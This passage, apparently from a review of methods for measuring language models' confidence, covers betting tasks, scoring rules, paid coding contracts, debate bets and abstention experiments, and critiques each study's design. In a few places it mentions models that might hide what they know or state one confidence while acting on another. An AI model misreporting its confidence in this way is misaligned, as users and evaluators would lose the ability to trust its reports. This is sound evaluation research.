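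Under linear utility, where every dollar is worth the same, the bettor maximises its average final wealth:

$$W\left(1 + f\,\frac{p-m}{m}\right).$$

This rises with $f$ for as long as $p$ is above $m$, so the best stake is everything.

Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of wealth is worth the same, and losing everything is infinitely bad. The bettor then maximises

$$p\ln\left(1-f+\frac{f}{m}\right) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

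Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{m+f(1-m)} = \frac{1-p}{1-f}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{p-m}{1-m}.$$

Gamblers call this fraction the Kelly criterion. If $p$ is below $m$, the same reasoning applies to a contract that pays when the event does not happen, and the fraction is $(m-p)/m$.

Suppose a linear bettor and a logarithmic bettor each have $100, and both believe that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Contracts that pay $1 on heads cost $0.25. The linear bettor stakes all $100 and ends with $400 or nothing. The logarithmic bettor stakes a third, about $33, and ends with $200 or about $67.

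The tester sees only the stake and has to infer the belief from it. Under logarithmic utility, $p = m + f(1-m)$, so a stake of $33 implies a belief of 50% and a stake of $100 implies certainty. Under linear utility, a bettor stakes all $100 whether they believe 26% or 99%, so that stake shows only that the belief is above 25%. Because the interpretation depends on the utility function, a prompt that offers a bet should specify what the model is to maximise, such as average final wealth or the average logarithm of final wealth.

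### Payments that make a true report the best one

Another approach is to ask for the probability that an answer is right, then pay according to that probability and whether the answer is right. Some payment formulas reward misreporting. Suppose the tester pays $x$ dollars if the answer is right and $1-x$ if it is wrong, where $x$ is the reported confidence. Anyone with a belief above 50% then earns the most on average by reporting 100%.

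The quadratic scoring rule, which Herrmann and Levinstein give in the form of the Brier score, removes that temptation. It pays $1-(1-x)^2$ if the answer is right and $1-x^2$ if it is wrong. With a true belief of $p$, the average payment is

$$1 - p(1-x)^2 - (1-p)x^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $x = p$. Any other report lowers the expected payment by the square of its distance from $p$. A person who believes 70% and reports 70% expects 79 cents, while reporting 100% lowers this to 70 cents. Reporting 80% loses only one cent, so the rule clearly discourages gross exaggeration but gives hardly any reason to be exact.

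A comparison with a lottery of known odds uses only choices. The tester offers the same prize in two ways:

- Option A wins the prize if the model's answer is right.
- Option B wins the prize if a ball drawn at random from a bag of 100 is red, and 80 of the balls are red.

An agent that wants the prize takes A if its confidence is above 80% and B if it is below. Changing the number of red balls until the choice switches reveals the confidence.

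To get it from a single report, the tester asks for the number of red balls, as a share $r$, at which the two options would be equally good. The tester then draws the actual share $q$ at random between 0 and 1. If $q$ is at least $r$ the agent gets the lottery, and otherwise it gets the bet on its answer. Its chance of winning is

$$rp + \int_r^1 q\,dq = rp + \frac{1-r^2}{2},$$

which is highest at $r = p$. With a belief of 70%, a report of 80% would leave the agent holding its own answer when the draw is 75%, although the lottery would then have been the better option. Reporting 60% has the opposite fault, because at a draw of 65% the agent would give up a 70% chance for a worse one.

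### How risk aversion shifts the reading

The abstention thresholds above are for a model that values points linearly. The table shows the thresholds for a model that doesn't. In the logarithmic rows, the model values its total score logarithmically and already has some points before the question.

| Attitude to points | Threshold at λ = 4 | Threshold at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.800 | 0.900 |
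| Logarithmic, starting with 100 points | 0.804 | 0.905 |
| Logarithmic, starting with 10 points | 0.843 | 0.960 |
| A lost point counts as much as two gained | 0.889 | 0.947 |

The model that answers at λ = 4 and abstains at λ = 9 has an implied confidence of 0.8 to 0.9 in the first row, but about 0.89 to 0.95 in the last. A prompt might mention a large starting total, which would make the logarithmic shift negligible but wouldn't help against a dislike of losses as such.

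An inclination to answer, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If training has left a model acting as though any answer, right or wrong, earned an extra point, its threshold at λ = 4 is 0.6, and a tester who assumes 0.8 will overestimate its confidence.

Stakes are even more sensitive to the bettor's attitude to risk. In the coin example, a $33 stake implied a belief of 50% under logarithmic utility. The same stake implies about 37% for a bolder bettor, whose utility is the square root of its wealth, and 75% for a more cautious one, whose utility is minus one divided by its wealth. Risk aversion also pulls reports under the quadratic rule towards 50%. For example, an agent whose belief is 80% and whose utility is the square root of the payment does best by reporting about 74%.

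The lottery comparison avoids this problem because it has only two outcomes, winning the prize and not winning it. An agent prefers a higher chance of winning however cautious it is. Tsakas (2021) explains in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that scoring rules can get the same protection by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. Under such a "binarized" quadratic rule, an agent that reported 80% on a right answer would get a 96% chance of the prize instead of 96 cents.

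A tester who prefers the points game can measure a model's attitude to risk, instead of assuming it, by first offering the same payoffs on random draws with stated odds. If the model starts accepting at 89% when λ is 4, the tester can use 89% as its threshold. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then fit the costs that best explain the decisions. This is useful for finding out what a model's choices favour. But the fit assumes that the stated probabilities are the model's beliefs, so it can't independently test whether they are.

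### When the prize is worth more in one outcome

The lottery comparison still fails when the value of the prize depends on the event. Tsakas (2022) gives the example of a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovery. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because she could spend it with him.

Suppose it is worth three times as much. A dollar if he recovers is then worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to her. A dollar from an unrelated lottery with odds $q$ is worth $q$ × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.2$q$. She is indifferent when $q$ is 25%, so the tester records a belief of 25%. More trials won't correct it. Her choices depend only on each probability multiplied by the value of money in that outcome, and many pairs give the same products up to scale:

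| Belief that he recovers | Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to if he doesn't |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 50% | 1/3 |

The women in these rows would all make the same choice in any given bet on his recovery. Savage acknowledged the problem in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Tsakas's remedy is to bet on something else that is informative about the event. Suppose a husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of a placebo, and his wife believes that the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%. The tester wants to know what she thinks his chance would be on the placebo. Rather than betting on his recovery, she bets on whether he got the placebo, once supposing that he recovers and once supposing that he doesn't. In either case she has no stake in which treatment he got, so her bets reveal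 that she puts the chance of a placebo at 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. These average to the known 50% only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 20%. Her estimate of his chance of recovery on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 10%.

Bets on a model's own answers may have the same flaw, since training has rewarded models for being right. If a model valued a prize more when it came with a correct answer, its bets would make it appear more confident than it is. A model trained to avoid seeming to profit from harm might turn down a good bet on a disaster, and the tester would underestimate the probability it assigns to that disaster. Tsakas's method could in principle separate these effects from belief, but it requires the model to reason correctly about two conditional bets, which adds a source of error. Choosing events that carry no obvious approval or blame is a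 simpler precaution.

### The objection that a model has nothing to gain

Herrmann and Levinstein's more basic objection is that a model can't receive the money from a bet or a Brier-score payment, and it is unclear that it would care about money even if it had a bank account. Every derivation above assumes an agent that wants the payoff. If the model doesn't want it, the payoff gives it no reason to be honest. They conclude that these methods are ineffective for finding out what a model believes, and propose looking for beliefs in its internal activations instead.

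They also wrote that models do not plan over the long term, which fits the chatbots of 2024 better than the agents now in use. But their point about payment doesn't depend on this, because an agent that spends its user's money doesn't itself become richer or poorer.

One reply is that the payoff can work as an instruction. Models learn in training to follow instructions, and a scoring rule shows which response the user would prefer. A model can follow the rule without wanting points, just as it can keep to a word limit without wanting to be brief. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses a payoff this way. It proposes adding to test questions the sentence "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the penalty for a wrong answer, $t/(1-t)$.

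A tester can check whether a model complies separately from what it knows by supplying the probability. Moon tested this on twelve versions of four small open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt showed a model its own answer to a question, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave a threshold and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. Moon's measure of the response to the threshold is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores it. The average was 0.037. It rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers, so the models were somewhat better at the arithmetic alone than at applying it to their own answers.

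The result is less bad than it looks, because a model that responds gradually around the right threshold also scores low, at 0.22 in Moon's example. Two of the four model families also gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated probability. Even so, a choice under a stated penalty is weak evidence of confidence for models like these. Results for larger models are mixed. Kumaran and colleagues found more abstention as the stated threshold rose, while Wang and colleagues found almost no change across penalties from 0.1 to 100. A tester should therefore run the check with supplied probabilities on the model in question before interpreting any of its bets.

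A payoff can also affect a model through training, where the score changes the model's weights and so its later behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that trains models to adapt their decisions to a confidence target in the prompt. An earlier method had failed to produce different behaviour for different targets. Training gives the points a real effect, but only in models trained this way.

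Neither version of this reply restores the incentive for honesty. If a model had some reason to hide what it knows, an imaginary dollar would not outweigh it. The tester can still measure whether a cooperative model uses its confidence when a rule calls for it. This is worth knowing because a deployed model has to do the same.

The other reply is that some tests of consistency don't require the tester to know the utility function. If a model declines a question at one penalty, it should also decline it at a higher one, as long as its confidence stays fixed and a heavier penalty makes a wrong answer worse. This holds for both cautious and bold models, and similar reasoning can apply to stated confidence and choices together. Moon found reversals of this kind on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst of the twelve versions. Random variation or a change of belief prompted by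 the threshold itself could explain some of these reversals.

Passing such a test shows much less than failing it, because a model that always abstains is perfectly consistent. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", reversals became rare, mainly because the models abstained on about nine in ten questions at every threshold.

### Scoring stated confidence by the decisions it would support

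The same payoffs can score a stated confidence without asking the model to choose. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* that good results on generic measures such as ECE don't necessarily lead to good decisions. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Behavioral Alignment Score, which instead measures how well a user would do by relying on the stated confidence.

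Imagine a user with threshold $t$ who accepts the model's answer whenever its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. The user gains 1 from a right answer, loses $t/(1-t)$ from a wrong one and gets 0 by rejecting it. Users differ in how much risk they can take, so BAS averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer scores $s$, because that is the share of users who accept it. A wrong answer scores

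$$\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s).$$

If the true probability of being right is $p$, the average score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its derivative, $1-(1-p)/(1-s)$, is zero at $s = p$, so the average score is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. Wu and colleagues prove that this remains true if some thresholds have more weight than others, provided every threshold has some weight. A hospital could therefore give more weight to high thresholds.

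A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. At 100% the score would be minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which gives −8.21. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes that a single near-certain error can dominate the total. The choice of cap can therefore change the total considerably. With a cap of 99.9999%, the same error would score −12.8. BAS figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same cap.

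Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on medical exam questions (MedQA), short factual questions (SimpleQA) and competition mathematics. The table shows results for four of the models. The "constant" columns show what each model would have scored if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | BAS | Constant | SimpleQA accuracy | BAS | Constant |
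|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 29.9% | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.0% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.0% | 0.57 | 0.55 | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4 | 80.8% | 0.39 | 0.49 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 0.00 |

The high scores on MedQA come mostly from accuracy. On SimpleQA, all twelve models scored below zero, the score a user would get by rejecting every answer. BAS can also differ widely between models with similar ECEs. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had ECEs of 68.1% and 68.8%, but BAS values of −2.97 and −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers were given with near-certain confidence.

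Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and keeping the most probable, raised its score to −0.25. Correcting its confidence with 1,000 marked questions raised the score to 0.02, about what the constant would earn. The corrected confidence no longer lowered the score, but it was little help in choosing between answers.

Wu and colleagues compute the decisions in BAS from the model's stated confidence, so the score involves no behaviour by the model, despite its name. Like ECE, it can't detect a model that states one confidence and acts on another.

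## Bets and paid work

To test whether a model acts on its confidence, a tester has to record that confidence and give the model a choice. Four studies from 2025 tried this with bets, paid contracts or something close to a bet. The money was fictional in all four, so the payoffs could influence the models only as instructions.

### A prediction market

Pal and colleagues took 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, and used the crowd's probability as a market price. The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each question had at least 100 forecasters and opened after every model's training data ended.

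A model first gave its belief about an event without seeing the market price. In one version it answered T or F to whether the event would happen, and the testers read the token probabilities; in the other it wrote out a probability. Then, in a separate request, it saw the price and bet up to $100, and was told to maximise either linear or logarithmic utility. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, which had a market price of 45.4%.

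The testers used the model's first probability to work out its best bet, then measured how far the actual bet was from the best one. The distance runs from 0 to 200, because a model can put $100 on one side when it should have put $100 on the other. They also recorded whether the model chose the right side, which is Yes if its probability was above the price and No if it was below. For example, a model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on No when the price is 70%.

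To check that the models could do this, the testers first offered bets on a fair coin, with heads priced at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet in all four cases. GPT-4o mini and Mistral made the best bet under linear utility but were off by $8 to $21 under logarithmic utility. Llama always chose the right side but was off by $33 to $50. Only Gemma bet on the wrong side, in two of the four cases.

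The Metaculus bets were much worse. At most 79% of bets were on the right side for any combination of model, confidence measure and utility function, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been. The choice of side was stable, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the linear and logarithmic versions, so random variation can't be the main cause of the poor bets.

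Small changes of belief can't explain all of this either. Suppose a model's first estimate is 47% and the price is 45.4%. If its estimate falls to 44% by the time it bets, its best bet under linear utility changes from $100 on Yes to $100 on No. Under logarithmic utility, the best bet changes only from about $3 on Yes to about $3 on No, so the poor results there must come from larger discrepancies.

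A model might also reasonably change its mind on seeing the price, which sums up the views of at least 100 people. Let $p$ be its first estimate, $m$ the price and $w$ the weight it gives to its own estimate. Its revised estimate differs from the price by

$$\big(wp + (1-w)m\big) - m = w(p-m).$$

This has the same sign as $p-m$ whenever $w$ is above zero, so giving weight to the market price is a reason for the model to bet less, but not to switch sides. For example, a model that starts at 60% and sees a price of 40% might settle on 50%. Under logarithmic utility, its best bet is still on Yes but falls from $33 to $17.

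The exception is a model that adopts the market price completely. By its new estimate, neither side is the better bet, but the prompt required it to pick one. If it picked at random, about half its bets would match its first estimate. A match rate well below half needs another cause, such as a habit of betting on Yes.

To discourage the model from deferring to the market, the testers told it that the market was inefficient and that it should form its own estimate before betting. However, they scored the bet against the model's first estimate, not this new one. Recording the new estimate would show whether a model had changed its mind or had bet against its current belief.

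### Contracts for coding work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their own success at programming. Their first experiment used 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed the model a task, told it not to solve it, and asked for the percentage chance that it would succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate request. For models with a reasoning mode, they switched it off so that these models could not work on the task before predicting.

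Every model was overconfident despite the warning, but most had an AUROC above 0.5. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, although several of their models discriminated better than most Claude models. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the trend may not hold for current models.

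In the second experiment, the model worked as a contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code had passed. Earlier offers, code and results stayed in the conversation.

Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that all their original models could solve and 193 that all of them failed. Nine offers, each solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and they ran each sequence once. Half the offers at every position were therefore solvable, and a model could not use earlier results to predict whether the next offer would be. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even on average. One that accepted only the solvable offers would earn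 an average of 50 cents per offer.

The paper compares two models in detail over the nine offers.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Improved slightly | Did not improve |
| Average stated chance of success | Hardly changed | Fell somewhat but stayed above 50% |
| Share of offers accepted | Hardly changed | Fell to about half by the fifth offer |
| Average profit per offer | Stayed near zero | Rose |

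Sonnet earned more without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. To see how this can happen, suppose a model is offered 100 tasks, 50 of which it can solve, and states only two levels of confidence.

| Stated chance of success | Solvable | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 15 |
| 70% | 15 | 35 |

The model's AUROC is 0.70. If it accepts whenever its stated chance of success is above 50%, the correct threshold for these payoffs, it takes all 100 offers and earns nothing. If it accepts only above 80%, it takes 50 offers, succeeds on 35 and fails on 15, for a profit of $20. The stated chances haven't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.70 and the model is still overconfident, since its stated chances average 80% and its true success rate is 50%. The stricter threshold earns a profit by using discrimination the model already had, without which accepting half the offers would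 still earn nothing.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also greatly increased their profits, mainly by accepting less often. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets, and the AUROC of several smaller models fell. No model's average stated chance fell to 50%.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models were risk averse. In the invented example, a model that is indifferent at a stated 80% must weigh a lost dollar as heavily as four gained ones, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. But this assumes that the model acts on the chance it states. A model that states 80% but acts on 50% would make the same choices without being risk averse, and the experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

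The third experiment tracked models' confidence during longer tasks. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that involves fixing problems in real software projects. On each task, a model could make up to 70 tool calls (commands it runs on a computer). It estimated its chance of success after each call and gave a final estimate after submitting its fix. The tasks take too many steps to solve in hidden reasoning before the first estimate, so the testers could include reasoning models.

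More experience of a task didn't reliably improve the estimates. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Just four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated between solved and unsolved tasks significantly better after submitting than after their first tool call. The Sonnets' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on the others slowly caught up. The reasoning models did no better than the rest. Rising confidence late in a task is therefore not a reliable sign that such an agent is making progress.

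### Betting on other models' answers

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether each answer would be correct. Four of the six answering models got between 90 and 97 questions right, and the other two got 22 and 38. The forecasters were given each question with a short description of each answering model. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and the forecasters were given the results after each round.

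In the control condition, the forecasters replied only Yes or No. In the betting condition, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction. They started with 1,000,000 LLMCoin, won their stake if they were right and lost it if they were wrong. Each forecaster did three runs per condition, for a total of nine runs and 5,400 predictions per condition.

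Accuracy was 79.1% in the control condition and 81.5% with betting. The p-value was 0.089, so a difference at least this large would arise about 9% of the time if betting had no effect. The test is less powerful than it would be with 5,400 independent predictions, because predictions within a run depend on one another. The comparison is effectively between nine control runs and nine betting runs, so one poor run can matter a lot. In one control run, Mistral predicted that a model would get only 37 answers right, when it got 97. Leaving out that run would cut the difference from 2.4 points to 1.5.

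The prompts also described the control forecaster as careful and the bettor as an expert gambler, so the currency was not the only difference between the conditions. Both conditions were less accurate than a simple rule. Predicting that the four strong models are always right and the two weak ones always wrong would have been correct 86.2% of the time. The betting runs improved by 12.0 points over the four rounds, compared with 2.9 for the control runs, but much of this may have come from discovering that rule. Three of the nine betting runs had the same accuracy as each other in each of the last three rounds, which suggests that they had settled on the same rule.

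The size of the bet was more informative.

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Some of this pattern comes from the growing bankroll. In the first round, 1,000,000 coins had to cover 150 bets, an average of at most 6,667 each. By the last round, the average bankroll allowed about 29,000 per bet, and accuracy had risen from 75.3% to 87.2%. Large bets therefore probably came mostly from later rounds, when the forecasters were more accurate. But the largest bets were right more often than last-round predictions in general, and more often than the strong models, which were right 94% of the time, so bet size probably carried some information about particular questions. Comparing large and small bets within the same round, and on the same answering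 model, would show how much.

The stakes can be used to rank predictions, but not as probabilities. The smallest bets were right 74% of the time, yet a bettor who is 74% sure has good reason to stake a lot at even odds. The control condition didn't ask for a percentage either, so the study can't show whether betting gives a better signal than asking for one directly.

A pilot of this size can show that the procedure works and uncover its practical problems. One intended forecaster, Kimi K2, repeatedly failed to complete the betting task, and three runs slightly overspent their bankrolls. The pilot can also give a rough effect size for planning a larger study. If the true effect were as large as the observed one, about 22 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Todasco presents the accuracy result as an estimate to follow up.

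### Two debaters who both expect to win

When a task is a contest with one winner, a tester can detect overconfidence without an answer key. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately stated a "bet" from 0 to 100, which the researchers treat as its probability of winning. The prompt told models to think of the bet as an amount in dollars.

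The rules allow no ties, so if two debaters have the same information, their estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100%. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones, for an average total of about 146% and 167% per pair.

Both sides of a single debate can reasonably be at least 75% confident of winning, although Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility. Each debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, and both may have just written excellent closing speeches. Across all debates, however, exactly half of debaters win, so the average confidence of calibrated debaters must be 50%, whatever each of them knows.

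The closing bets also allow a stricter check that does not depend on who the judges said had won. Both sides were more than 75% confident in 37 of the 60 debates, and exactly one side was in another 19, which makes 93 debaters. Each of those 56 debates had only one winner, so at most 56 of the 93 debaters, or about 60%, can have won. Avoiding the judges' verdicts is useful because the panel of AI judges was unreliable. It was unanimous in only 38% of debates and favoured the side opposing the motion in 72%.

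Telling the models more about the contest made them less overconfident. When they knew that they were debating an identical copy of themselves, their confidence started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. When they were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. When copies debating each other were instead told to consider why the opponent might win, confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

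### Design faults and their signs in the data

The debate bets raise a problem with payoffs. According to the prompt for the model that later analysed these bets, a debater who won kept its own bet and received its opponent's, while a debater who lost forfeited its bet. With a chance $p$ of winning, a bet of $b$ and an opponent's bet of $b'$, the average gain is

$$p\,b' - (1-p)\,b.$$

A higher bet only increases the possible loss, so the best bet is zero at any level of confidence. If the rules instead meant that the winner gained its own bet as well as its opponent's, the best bet would be 100 for anyone with a chance of winning above 50%. Neither version rewards a bet equal to one's probability of winning.

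Bets driven by the payoff would cluster at 0 or 100, or come with reasoning about winnings. One debater did reason that it should "bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend", since its opponent would surely bet high too. But this seems to have been uncommon, as the analysing model rated 3% to 12% of bets, depending on the condition, as higher than the confidence in the debater's private notes. Models told that their chance was 50% made an average opening bet of 50.0, which also suggests that most treated the bet as a probability. The study therefore in effect measured stated confidence, and it can't show whether models act on that confidence.

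Examples in a prompt can bias a model's choices. The logarithmic version of Pal's betting prompt contains one worked example, in which the bettor's estimate is ten points above the price and the right bet is on Yes. If models imitated it, they would bet on the right side more often when their first estimate was above the price than when it was below. Comparing the match rates in these two cases would test for this, as would reversing the example. The coin-toss prompt has an example of each kind, but the second wrongly gives a bet of $13.30 on No for a belief of 15% and a price of 25%, where the Kelly formula gives $40. GPT-4o and the Gemini models weren't misled, but a weaker model might have been.

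Instructions can have a similar effect. Barkan's contract prompt told models to decline any offer they weren't confident about, and to take past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Sonnet 3.5 may just have been following these instructions. An instruction that acts directly on the decision would lower acceptance more than it lowers stated confidence, which is the pattern Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. Running the same offers without those sentences would help separate instruction-following from risk aversion.

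Collecting the confidence and the choice in one reply makes them look more consistent. In Barkan's study, the models wrote their chance of success and then, on the same line, YES or NO. For each level of winnings, the researchers found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted offers from declined ones, and nearly all decisions fitted it. They take this as evidence that the decisions were approximately rational. But each model had just written its confidence when it chose, and a high fit is easy to get when a model rarely declines. If a model accepts 95% of offers, a threshold of zero fits 95% of its decisions, so the fit is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the share of the more common choice.

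The selection of tasks can also make a model seem to know its own abilities better than it does. Barkan's offers left out the 676 tasks that some of the original models solved and others failed. The remaining tasks were either easy or hard for all of those models, so a model could make a profit by recognising difficult code, without knowing anything about its own abilities. If models profited this way, another model's stated confidence would predict a model's success about as well as its own stated confidence does.

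## Answering, abstaining, delegating and looking things up

A deployed model has to choose between answering a question, admitting that it doesn't know, handing the question to someone else and looking the answer up. It faces this choice far more often than a request to bet, which users seldom make. The best choice depends on how likely the model is to be right, so a tester can use any of these decisions as a scenario-based probe. The method comes largely from research on animals, which can't report how sure they are.

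### The opt-out task

In an opt-out task, an animal faces tests of varying difficulty and may decline them. Suppose a rat has to press one lever after a short sound and another after a long one. A correct press earns six food pellets, a wrong press earns none, and declining earns three. The rat does best by taking the test whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If it can sense its own uncertainty, it should decline more often when the sound's length is close to the boundary between short and long. It should also be right more often on tests it chooses to take than on tests it can't decline.

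But the rat could behave this way without sensing uncertainty. It may have learned that declining brings the most reward after sounds of medium length, just as it learned which lever to press after short ones. In another version of the task, the rat presses a lever and then waits for a reward that comes only if it was right. It can stop waiting at any time and start a new trial. If the rat waits longer after right choices than after wrong ones on trials with the same sound, the sound can't explain the difference.

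Kumaran and colleagues based their experiment on tasks of both kinds. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, based two games on animal research. Ackerman avoids direct questions because models can convincingly imitate human reports of uncertainty. A choice with consequences is harder to imitate, but the objection about the rat still applies, because a model might decline questions that look obscure or technical whether or not it knows the answers.

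### GPT-4o with a fifth option

Kumaran and colleagues ran their experiment in four phases, mainly on GPT-4o. They took 1,000 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and gave each four options: the right answer, a similar wrong one, a dissimilar wrong one and an unrelated one.

In the first phase, the model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, rescaled to improve calibration. In a separate request, they showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They took both measures before offering abstention because a fifth option draws probability away from the other four, so a measure taken afterwards would partly reflect the decision it was supposed to predict.

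The second phase added option 5, which the prompt told the model to choose if it saw no clearly correct answer. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 637 | 363 | – |
| Four options and abstention | 300 | 134 | 566 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%, a small gain given that it abstained on more than half of the questions. The number of right answers fell by 53% and the number of wrong ones by 63%, so GPT-4o chose which questions to skip only slightly better than chance. Its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers well on a different set of questions, with an AUROC of 0.90. If they did as well here, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest token probabilities would probably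 have given an accuracy above 90%.

The researchers fitted a curve that relates the chance of abstaining to the confidence $c$ from the first phase:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-c)/\tau}}.$$

Here $T$ is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and $\tau$ measures how gradual the change is around that point. For GPT-4o, $T$ was about 0.77 and $\tau$ about 0.20, so abstention falls gradually as confidence rises rather than dropping sharply at 77%. By this curve, the model abstains about 79% of the time at 50% confidence, and still about 25% of the time at 100%.

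To test for the equivalent of the rat's middling sounds, Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other predictors of abstention: GPT-4o's success rate on the question over 20 runs with the options shuffled, the similarity between the question and text retrieved from Wikipedia, and a numerical summary of the question's wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of them. But the numerical summary kept only 23% of the variation between questions, so it may have left out features that make a question look hard.

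Option 5 is also ambiguous. A model that chooses it may be unsure of the answer, or may have taken the warning seriously and concluded that none of the four options is right. The sample is also skewed towards models that abstain often. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B abstained on between 27% and 82% of questions. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B too, but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4%.

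### Changing the model's internal activity

The second phase showed that confidence predicts abstention, but not that confidence causes it. To test for a cause, in the third phase the researchers altered a model's internal activity. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4o, so they used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2025.

They selected 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred answering. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. For each group, they averaged the activity inside the model just before it answered, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity during a new question should make the model behave as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

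On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when steered towards low confidence and 53.7% when steered towards high confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This division is less informative than it sounds, because Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability. It therefore abstained exactly when option 5, the abstention option, had a higher probability than the most probable real answer. The "shift of confidence" is a change in the gap between those two probabilities, so it is bound to account for much of the change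 in choices.

The vector also came from questions that differed in how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so it may represent a tendency to choose option 5 as well as a level of confidence. A cleaner test would derive the vector from the first phase, where option 5 didn't exist, and apply it in the second. The experiment still shows that a signal inside the model controls abstention. In Gemma, though, the available confidence signals predict correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62 for token probability and at most 0.59 for a measure read from the model's internal activity.

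### Setting the threshold by instruction

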